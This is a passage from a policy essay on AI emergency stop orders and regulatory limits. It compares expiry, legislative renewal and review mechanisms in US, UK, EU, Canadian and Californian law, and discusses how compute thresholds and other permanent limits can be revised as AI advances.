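Wilkinson and colleagues think a binding agreement may become possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction untenable. They studied the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry worm and COVID-19. Governments coordinated best in 2008, when all the major economies were in trouble at once and governments understood the cause well enough to act and could use existing central banks and finance ministries. The pandemic was just as global, but governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and produced few binding rules for the next pandemic.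 Wilkinson and colleagues don't claim a general law, which three cases couldn't establish.

Their conditions imply that a rival's breakthrough, the emergency most likely to prompt a demand for a waiver, is a poor occasion for an agreement, because one country gains from it while the other is afraid. An accident that damaged banks in both countries would be a better occasion. Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to draft agreements now, with sections they can adapt to whatever happens. They cite an American proposal to phase down certain refrigerant gases, which was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

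In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published on 6 July, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue for creating an international AI agency immediately. Ten days later, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. That attack and the summer's other incidents did not lead to an agency or a treaty, but in September the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help with false alarms because one government could ask the other about a suspicious training run before suspending its own limit, though the other might not answer truthfully.

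## Keeping emergency orders temporary

The EU suspended its budget rules for 45 months, and some American COVID-19 vaccines kept their emergency status for more than two years after the public health emergency ended. An AI stop order could also outlast its emergency, because officials who lift it risk blame if something goes wrong. A waiver could last because companies that profit from it will lobby to keep it. Legislators can prevent emergency measures from persisting in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to act and what happens if nobody does.

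| Device | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic expiry** | An official who wants to extend the order | The order ends |
| **Legislative renewal** | The legislature, by voting to extend the order | The order ends |
| **Legislative termination** | The legislature, by voting to end the order | The order continues |
| **Written finding** | The official, by setting out evidence and reasons | The order lapses if the statute says so; otherwise it stands until someone challenges it |
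| **Judicial review** | Usually the company, by suing; under some laws the government, by applying to a court | The order stands if the company had to sue, and ends if the government had to apply |
| **Least restrictive measure** | The official, by choosing the mildest measure that would work | A broader order than necessary stays in force |
| **Investigation afterwards** | A body named in the statute | The order is unaffected, but officials may repeat their mistakes |

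Some of these devices depend on others. A judge can't easily tell whether a milder measure would have worked unless the official has explained in writing why it wouldn't. An official who shuts down a model because of its hacking skills, for example, should have to say why stopping it from running code would not be enough.

### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, a US Senate committee studying an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 found that three others were also still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act requires a president to publicly declare an emergency before using the many powers that other statutes reserve for emergencies. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and each chamber of Congress must meet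 every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Originally, majorities in both chambers could end an emergency without the president's agreement.

The Supreme Court removed that last check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. It ruled that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without giving the president the chance to sign or veto the measure. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply. Ending an emergency that the president wants to keep now takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so 34 senators can keep it in force. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him.

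*Chadha* would also prevent an AI law from letting Congress cancel a stop order by a simple vote of both chambers. But the law could make every order expire unless Congress passed another law to extend it, because the president would then need Congress's agreement to keep an order in force, rather than Congress needing the president's agreement to end it.

By 24 June 2026, presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the act, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). Forty-eight were in force in 2025 (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, 2025), and most of those provide the legal basis for economic sanctions. In the September 2025 update of *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) counted 77 emergencies under the main sanctions statute, 46 of them still in force. Such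 emergencies often last nearly a decade. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iran was holding American embassy staff hostage. The hostages came home in 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency, including in November 2025.

Congress has rarely used the powers it has left. By February 2025 its members had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and one had become law. That resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it. A Senate committee carried out the six-monthly review twice in 1979 and 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress again discussing whether to end an emergency until 2005 or 2006. The act sets no penalty for skipping a review, so the emergencies continued.

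Presidents can also get around an expiry date by declaring a new emergency. In June 2012 President Obama declared one that protected the same Russian property as an emergency declared in 2000, and he let the older one expire a year later. When a temporary export-control act lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep its regulations in force. Congress passed a permanent export-control law in 2018, which the government later used against Fable 5, but President Trump renewed the 2001 emergency again in August 2025.

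A long emergency can be legitimate. Iran's government remained hostile after the hostages came home, and Congress has often told presidents to use the sanctions statute. But the act does not require a president to show each year that the emergency still exists. According to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026), Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office in 2025 and extended it in January 2026 without further explanation. In between, his administration tried to block wind power, which is hard to reconcile with an energy shortage.

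Courts often refuse to decide whether a declared emergency is real. Diamond wants judges to look harder at the stated reasons when officials seem to be acting in bad faith. Judges already enforce the legal limits on emergency powers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under the sanctions statute, more than ten months after he announced the broadest of them. On the same day he imposed new tariffs under a 1974 trade law, which limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. A victory after ten months would help an AI developer little, because its banned model would probably be out of date by then.

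### Rising majorities, political checks and open lawbreaking

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal scholars argued about whether better rules could keep emergency powers temporary. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed requiring the legislature to approve an emergency repeatedly, by larger and larger majorities.

| Stage | Support needed in the legislature | Duration |
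|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | None | One week, or two if the legislature is not in session |
| First vote | A simple majority | Two or three months |
| Second vote | 60 percent | Two months |
| Third vote | 70 percent | Two months |
| Each later vote | 80 percent | Two months |

If the US Senate used this scheme, 21 of its 100 members could end an emergency after about seven months. A president who expected to need the opposition's votes would have a reason to use the powers with restraint from the start. Ackerman worried that the president might hide embarrassing facts to win those votes, so he wanted opposition parties to control the committees that oversee the emergency.

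Ackerman drew on the Roman Republic, whose dictators held emergency powers for at most six months and could not renew them. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and none of them broke the rule. But he notes that Rome chose its dictators from a small aristocracy used to holding office briefly.

Large majorities for extending an emergency can persist, as they did in France. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the National Assembly extended a state of emergency by 551 votes to 6. Eight months later, just after an attack in Nice, it voted for another extension by 489 to 26, or 95 percent of the votes cast for or against. The emergency lasted almost two years, and Parliament then wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. Ackerman had allowed for repeated attacks, but his scheme would have done little in France until support fell.

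The scheme would also be hard to adopt in the United States. Ackerman thought a constitutional amendment had no chance and suggested a statute instead, but a later Congress could repeal the statute's supermajority rules with an ordinary law. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, reject the idea that a crisis calls for a separate set of constitutional rules.

For AI, the most serious problem is that political support for an emergency order may fade before the danger does. Fear usually subsides in the months after a terrorist attack, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous seven months later. Under Ackerman's rule, 21 senators could put that model back online by blocking renewal of the order. The rule suits waivers better, because ending a waiver restores a protection.

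Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think all such schemes rely too much on legislatures and courts. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that only the executive has the information and speed to manage a crisis. Legislators hand over broad powers because they can't write a detailed law in time and fear blame for doing nothing. Judges defer to executive officials, who know more than they do. Posner and Vermeule conclude that elections and public opinion restrain presidents far more than statutes do, and that a president who needs the public's trust can earn it, for instance by appointing members of the other party.

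The record of the National Emergencies Act supports Posner and Vermeule's view that politics is the real check, while the tariff ruling counts somewhat against it. But voters can't judge a decision they know nothing about. The government never published its evidence against Fable 5, and few people could have tested the model. Written findings, reports and lawsuits produce much of the information that public opinion depends on, so the legal duties behind them would be worth having even if Posner and Vermeule are right.

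Oren Gross would keep the most extreme emergency measures outside the law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes that officials may break the law when they think a crisis demands it, provided they admit it openly and ask the public to approve afterwards. If the public refuses, the officials face punishment. Casey and colleagues describe American presidents working in much this way in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Presidents acted without authority, knowingly risking impeachment and personal lawsuits, and Congress then decided whether to ratify their actions or cover their damages. Gross's approach makes officials bear the risk personally, as Obstfeld recommended for escape clauses. It also makes emergency acts poor precedents for later ones, because everyone agrees they were illegal.

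Ackerman objects that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up more fear so they can keep doing it. The risk of punishment is also smaller than it used to be. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. Gross's proposal would work especially badly for stop orders, because a developer could refuse to obey an order that the official admitted was illegal. An illegal waiver would meet less resistance, since the developer would want to use it.

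### Thirty days in Britain

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. The regulations must be proportionate, and ministers must show that existing laws might be too slow or too weak. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they last at most 30 days. Ministers can then make new regulations, but Parliament must approve those too.

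These defaults are much stricter than the American ones, but no British government has used the powers. In March 2020 ministers ordered England's first lockdown under a public health act from 1984, which gives Parliament 28 days to approve urgent regulations, not counting long recesses. The House of Commons debated the lockdown rules on 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect. Ministers said that the 2004 act was for sudden emergencies that left no time to use other laws. That reading was defensible, but it also let them avoid the vote within a week that the 2004 act requires.

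Nobody has used the 2004 act, so it provides no evidence about whether Parliament would refuse to renew emergency regulations. Its disuse does show that strict time limits achieve little when officials can choose a looser power instead. An American statute with a 30-day limit on AI stop orders would have the same weakness if officials could still use export controls, which have no such limit.

### Emergency powers and natural disasters

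The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report in *Emergencies* (2022) that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency rules. They scored constitutions by how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gains. They then examined how many people died in natural disasters, adjusting for each disaster's severity. Natural disasters are useful for this comparison because a government can't start an earthquake to gain power.

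Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. Basic human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They had not expected the result on deaths and think the most likely explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

This is a correlation, and badly run governments may be more likely both to write sweeping emergency powers and to respond poorly to floods. The powers also differ from an AI stop order, because switching off a model may directly remove the danger, while censoring newspapers does not help rescue survivors. The study is better evidence against broad emergency powers than against narrow ones. It gives legislators a reason to let officials stop a model without also letting them, for example, suspend any user they choose.

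### Limits on Federal Reserve lending

Congress has also restricted an emergency power after seeing officials use it. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG to stop its failure from spreading. It relied on a law from the 1930s that allowed loans to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Many people in Congress thought the rescue had rewarded reckless companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the power in several ways:

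- The Federal Reserve can lend only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, and cannot design one to save a single company.
- The treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance.
- Borrowers must be solvent and provide enough security to protect taxpayers.
- The Federal Reserve must report to Congress within seven days, with updates every 30 days.

Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the response in 2008, argue in *Firefighting* (2019) that these and other restrictions took away tools that officials will need again. A central bank may have to save one company quickly, before a panic spreads and there is a broad group to help. Supporters of the restrictions reply that, as in the flood plain problem, companies and lenders that expect a rescue take more risks, so the rescues cause some of the crises. Senators Elizabeth Warren and David Vitter thought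 the limits were still too loose and proposed tighter ones in 2015.

The pandemic was the first large test of the new rules. Between 17 March and 9 April 2020, the Federal Reserve announced nine emergency lending programmes, so needing the treasury secretary's approval did not noticeably slow it down. That November, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend several of them beyond the end of the year, although the Federal Reserve wanted to keep them. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve created a one-year programme for banks. The programme stopped making new loans on schedule in March 2024.

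These cases suggest that requiring a second official's approval and an expiry date can limit a crisis response without making it ineffective. They do not settle the dispute, because both crises threatened many institutions at once, and nobody has yet had to respond to a crisis at a single firm, like AIG's, under the new rules.

The ban on helping a single company does not transfer directly to AI, since a stop order usually has to name one model. But Congress could require officials to state the dangerous capability in general terms and apply the same standard to every developer.

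### Expiry dates for AI stop orders

After the Fable 5 order, the Atlantic Council proposed similar limits. Officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending public access to a model. The commerce and intelligence committees in both chambers would receive the finding within 48 hours, and a suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

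The 48-hour rule would have given Congress the government's reasons for the Fable 5 order by 14 June, but on 3 August senators were still asking which standards applied. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days. The required finding of ongoing harm might have prevented the order, since nobody had publicly identified any harm from the model. If Congress wants officials to be able to act before an attack, the finding should also cover serious and imminent risk.

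Requiring new evidence for each renewal prevents officials from copying out the old order every month. But it could also let the order restricting a dangerous model lapse merely because nothing had changed. Suppose testers show in June that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the developer has not fixed it by July. The June evidence is still valid, but it is no longer new. Congress could instead require officials to repeat the tests and find again that the danger remains. The repeat results would count as new evidence on a generous reading, and they would show whether a repair had worked.

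It also matters who grants the renewal. If the commerce secretary could do so alone, orders might continue year after year, as the emergencies about Iran have. Congress would be a stronger check, but it may be too slow. The expedited procedure in the National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 days and the full chamber three more, then gives the other chamber the same time. That is 36 days even if both chambers agree on the text, so a 30-day order would end before Congress had to finish voting. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill described by The Preamble, would apply the same 30-day limit to national emergencies in general. A House committee approved it unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

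A judge could decide on a renewal within days and examine secret evidence that officials would not want to share with 535 members of Congress. The best arrangement may be for a court to approve the first few renewals and for Congress to vote only if officials want a restriction to last many months. By then the government should have had time to use its ordinary powers or ask for a new law.

Thirty days should also be a maximum. In the earlier example, the suspension of Fable 5 was no longer worthwhile after a week of reassuring tests. Officials would notice this in a weekly review, but an official who waited for the expiry date would keep the model offline about three weeks too long.

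Automatic expiry encourages officials to test quickly, but the developer may stall until the order runs out. A statute could address this by pausing the countdown while the developer withholds access that testers need. Expiry is also riskier for orders against publishing a model's weights than for orders on hosted models. If an order on a hosted model lapses by mistake, officials can issue another one, but if an order against publication lapses for a day, the developer could release the weights, which can't be undone. Congress could let hosted access resume by default after 30 days but keep publication on hold until a court rules.

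Ackerman wanted governments to compensate innocent people detained in an emergency. A government could likewise compensate a developer if a court later found that officials had no reasonable basis for a stop order. Developers might then cooperate more readily, and the department would have to explain the expense to Congress. But losing a leading model for a month could cost a developer billions of dollars, and officials who feared a bill of that size might hesitate in a real emergency. A cap on compensation would reduce this problem.

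California's expert advisers recommend that the state's proposed stop power include an after-action review and a procedure for rescinding orders. Rescinding an order lets officials restore a model as soon as it is safe, without waiting for an expiry date. But an order continues until somebody rescinds it, so the legislature would also need to set an expiry date.

The state may already have some of the people it needs to advise on whether a model is safe to restore. Random Lengths News reports that Governor Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws: SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. An organization that certified a model before the emergency should not review what went wrong, because it might have to criticize its own work.

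Canada has the most useful experience with reviews of this kind. Its Emergencies Act requires the government to set up an inquiry within 60 days after an emergency ends, and the inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days. In February 2022 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau used the act for nine days against truck drivers and other protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The inquiry questioned Trudeau and his ministers in public and obtained many internal documents. In February 2023 its head, Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded with some reluctance that the government had met the legal standard for using the act. A federal judge ruled in January 2024 that the government had not met that standard.

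The two disagreed partly because the standard was open to interpretation, but Canadians could read the evidence and both sets of reasons. The statute had set the deadlines in advance, so the inquiry did not depend on the government's goodwill. An American or Californian law could set similar deadlines for reviewing stop orders, and also require a review when officials considered an order and decided against it. Otherwise reviewers would learn nothing about the emergencies that officials missed.

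## Revising permanent limits

A stop order can expire after 30 days because officials can issue another one if the danger remains. A fixed limit must last much longer, since companies have little reason to change their plans for a rule that will soon expire. But AI changes so quickly that a limit can stop covering the models its drafters had in mind. Legislators therefore need a way to correct the limit without letting companies bargain it away.

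### How compute thresholds age

The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk by default, and gives its developer extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold dates from 2023, when very few models exceeded it. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold and 22 more that it could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

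California's threshold of 10^26 is becoming outdated in the same way, a few years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above it. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, or 61 by 2030 if investment stalls. The counts rise because developers keep training larger models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months.

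The same thresholds can also miss powerful models. A developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which is called *inference scaling*. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times as much computation when it runs. Its training would fall below the EU's threshold by a factor of ten. Few customers would pay for that much computation on every question, but a company might pay for it in its own research. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists three other ways to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model.

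Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long computation during use. The EU instead lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but the Commission has to notice the model first.

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, well below the EU's threshold. By then the threshold would cover many unremarkable models and miss some with abilities that officials once considered dangerous.

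Whether to raise or lower a threshold therefore depends on its purpose. Outside experts considered this in a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body. If regulators want an early look at the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models grow. If they want to cover every model with a certain ability, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. The experts recommended raising it to 10^26, mainly so a regulator with limited staff could examine each model properly. In April 2025 that would have cut the number of covered models from about 30 to two.

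The Commission has not followed this advice, although it can change the number without a new act of Parliament. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The legal text of 27 July, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The omnibus took effect that day and postponed the high-risk duties, a revision nobody had planned when the act passed.

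### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. As an illustration, it suggests covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The company's duties could then extend to risks that aren't tied to any single model, such as a spy on the staff, a stolen algorithm, or hundreds of small models working together.

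They also think training computation will become harder to define. A law has to specify whether failed training runs count, and whether the computation counts when a developer uses one model to write training data for another. It also has to specify what happens if a covered model designs a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies could design their training around the answers. A law triggered by dangerous abilities would have a worse problem, because a company could avoid its duties by not looking for those abilities.

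California already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. A spending test would work better for a laboratory that raises billions from investors before it sells anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based test to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They are probably right, but a dollar threshold also becomes outdated. Epoch estimates that investment in the largest training run has grown about threefold a year. A company whose spending grew that fast would go from $120 million to more than $1 billion in two years.

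Companies might also try to evade the rules by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They take more seriously the risk that dangerous abilities will spread to cheap models made by smaller developers, and concede that regulating only large companies might then be inadequate. This would matter more for a ban than for a disclosure rule, because a ban that bound only the ten largest developers would leave the eleventh free to build the forbidden model. A legislature could use the company test for routine duties, such as audits, and apply prohibitions to everyone.

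### How far a limit can fall behind between reviews

Suppose a legislature reviews its limit once a year and the ability it is worried about doubles every four months. The ability doubles three times between reviews, growing eightfold. In general, an ability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

The four-month figure comes from measurements of METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Eightfold growth would take a model from two-hour tasks to 16-hour ones. Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026), but the trend is disputed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about six and a half months since 2019. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable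 with its current tasks. The table shows how much the choice of doubling time matters.

| Doubling time | Growth between annual reviews | Growth between six-monthly reviews | Growth between quarterly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 6.5 months | 3.6 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |

A model that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. But these figures leave out the time it takes to change a rule. If a revision takes effect six months after reviewers collect their evidence, a limit under annual review can rest on evidence that is 18 months old. With a four-month doubling time, the length of the tasks models can do would have grown about 23-fold by then. Reviewing every six months would reduce that growth to eightfold, as would keeping annual reviews but putting each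 revision into effect immediately.

Legislators who can't review a limit often should set a stricter one at the start. Suppose they think a model becomes too dangerous to release when its time horizon reaches 80 hours. With annual reviews that take effect immediately, the limit should start at 10 hours, so that an eightfold increase over the year would not take models past 80. With quarterly reviews, it could start at about 48 hours. Companies that want a looser limit therefore have a reason to support a well-staffed reviewer.

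### Who can change the limit

In the table, tightening means covering more models or restricting them further. For a compute threshold, that means lowering the number.

| Method | Who can loosen the limit | Who can tighten it | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scheduled review** | The legislature, after reviewers report | The legislature, after reviewers report | The limit stays the same |
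| **Agency adjustment** | The agency | The agency | The limit stays the same |
| **Automatic indexing** | Nobody needs to act | Nobody needs to act | The limit follows a formula |
| **Expert advice with a duty to respond** | The officials who receive it, with reasons | The officials who receive it, with reasons | The limit stays the same, unless the statute puts the advice into effect |
| **Sunset clause** | Anyone who can block renewal | The legislature | The limit ends |
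| **One-way rule** | Only the legislature | The agency | The limit stays the same |

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature can ignore the advice. Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, ministers can also reject an independent committee's advice, but they must publicly respond to its annual reports and publicly explain why if they set a carbon budget different from the one it recommended.

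Congress went further when it wanted to close military bases, which almost every member supported in principle but opposed in their own district. From 1991, an independent commission drew up lists of bases to close. Once the president approved a list, it took effect unless Congress rejected it as a whole. Congress rejected none of the four lists between 1991 and 2005. A commission on AI limits could similarly propose its changes as one package, so that companies and their allies could not get individual changes removed.

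*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours letting regulators revise thresholds quickly and cites the Commission's power as a model. An agency may leave such a power unused, as the Commission did in 2026. It may also use the power to satisfy lobbyists, since companies would know exactly whom to persuade. The EU guards against this by giving Parliament and the Council at least three months to object, but that also delays urgent tightening.

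An index adjusts a threshold without requiring officials to decide on each change. Legislators can end up constantly renegotiating a threshold that has no index, as they did with the minimum tax. Congress created that tax in 1969, aiming it at a small number of rich households that had paid no income tax. It did not tie the exemption in a later version to inflation, so the tax threatened to reach millions of middle-income people. Legislators passed one temporary fix after another until they indexed the exemption in January 2013.

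The Joint Research Centre's experts suggest, as one option, keeping the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. When the largest was Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's list would have exceeded it. This approach might suit a disclosure rule aimed at the newest models, but it would suit a ban badly because a single foreign developer could raise the limit tenfold for everyone by training a model with ten times as much compute as the previous largest.

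### One-way rules

Legislators who fear lobbying more than excessive caution can let an agency tighten a limit quickly but require new legislation to loosen it. In the United States, for example, the Energy Department can raise minimum efficiency standards for household appliances but, since 1987, has not been allowed to lower them. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30 percent more efficient. The Bush administration tried to substitute a 20 percent increase, and in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the law forbade this.

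Officials can sometimes get around a rule against loosening standards by changing a definition. In 2020 the US Department of Energy created a separate class for fast dishwashers, which at first had no efficiency standard. An AI agency could do the same by deciding that some kind of model was not a frontier model, so a rule against loosening AI limits would have to cover definitions and exemptions too.

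A one-way rule, under which an agency can tighten a limit but only the legislature can loosen it, is harmful if the original limit was too strict. Suppose a limit is equally likely to be too strict, which causes 10 units of harm a year, or too loose, which causes 40. The agency can correct a mistake in three months and the legislature in three years. Under the one-way rule, a limit that is too strict causes 30 units of harm before the legislature corrects it, and one that is too loose causes 10 before the agency does, for an average of 20. If the agency could correct both kinds of mistake, the average would be 6.25.

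That comparison assumes that the agency loosens a limit only when it should. Suppose instead that companies or a president might pressure it into wrongly loosening the limit, and that the legislature would then take three years to repair the damage, at a cost of 120. The one-way rule is better if the chance of this happening is above about 11 percent. If legislation took ten years, that threshold would rise only to about 12 percent, because an overly strict limit and a wrongly loosened one would both last longer.

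A one-way rule may also make officials reluctant to tighten a limit, because they could not undo a mistake themselves. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting the agency tighten a limit for a year at a time. The tighter version would lapse unless the legislature confirmed it, and the original limit would stay in force either way.

### Sunsets on permanent rules

Dickinson and Frazier argue that AI statutes should expire unless legislators renew them. Such a sunset clause puts the burden of proof on the rule's supporters, who must show, for example, that an audit requirement has actually reduced risk. It also gives legislators a chance to remove a compute threshold that no longer makes sense. Dickinson and Frazier combine the clause with a review, and the statute sets the review's questions, timing and reviewers in advance.

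There is no good overall figure for how often legislatures renew such laws without examining them, and the best-known cases differ. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept an expiry date for one of the other two, which let the government collect business records, and extended it several times with little change. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using this provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When it next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended that practice. The deadline gave critics an opportunity, but they could use it only because Snowden had leaked what the government was doing.

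Texas has used sunsets more systematically. Since 1977 its state agencies have generally faced abolition about every 12 years, and a commission with its own staff reviews each one first. The state has abolished around 40 agencies outright, though most agencies survive review, often with changes. About 35 states had adopted sunset laws by the early 1980s, but roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took so much work.

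A useful law can also expire because its supporters lack the votes when it comes up for renewal. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the ban to another bill, but then rejected that bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban ended that September.

A developer can therefore treat a sunset as a chance that the limit will disappear. In the invented example, a laboratory facing a fine of 12 paused because pausing would cost it 8 and carrying on would cost it 9. If the law is due to expire first and has an 80 percent chance of renewal, the cost of carrying on falls to 7.8, and the laboratory no longer plans to pause. It may also start building data centres for when the limit ends, which gives it more reason to lobby against renewal. Sunsets are safer for reporting duties, or for exemptions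 from a limit, than for the limit itself.

### Radical optionality

All these methods apply only after a legislature has adopted a limit. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), would mostly delay adopting one. In *Radical Optionality*, they argue that governments should first build the capacity to regulate, including expert institutions, flexible legal powers and access to information from companies. They recommend reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models before release, and definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and AI companies very little.

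Their argument rests on uncertainty about how AI will develop and the time it takes to build an institution. A government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably act too late, but one that adopts detailed rules now may aim them at the wrong technology. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how the EU has already had the second problem. Its drafters first wrote rules for particular uses of AI, then added a compute threshold when general-purpose models became important, and then saw developers shift towards using more computation when models are run.

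Leicht is also sceptical of limits that apply only once a model reaches a certain ability. If the test is vague, companies can't tell when the limit will apply, and if it is precise, they can train a model to do badly on it. Politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing when it passes. He doubts that anyone yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, though he supports transparency rules and opposed the moratorium on state laws.

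The main objection to radical optionality is that a government that waits may lose the chance to bind anyone. By the time officials have the information they want, a developer may have published the weights of a dangerous model, or hospitals and banks may depend on systems that a limit would remove. Companies may be richer and better able to block a bill, and voters may have forgotten the incidents that made them want a limit. Winter and Bullock use this risk to justify building capacity early, but it is also a reason to adopt some limits early. A government with wide powers and no fixed limit must also decide case by case whether to act, and companies can expect it to hesitate when using those powers becomes expensive.

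Testing capacity can also disappear, since a later government that disliked a testing agency could cut its budget without repealing any law. Leicht points out that campaigners who describe an enormous problem but propose a small solution give politicians little reason to join them, and few legislators would fight hard for a testing budget.

Winter and Bullock could answer that a bad early limit might also waste the opportunity. Colorado's 2024 act met so much opposition that the legislature replaced it before it applied, and legislators elsewhere may now be more cautious. That risk is a good reason to start with limits that are simple to state. A legislature could already forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that fails a test for help with biological weapons, and let a new agency choose and update the test. A lasting cap on AI research done by AI would be much harder to write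 today because there is no agreed way to measure such research.
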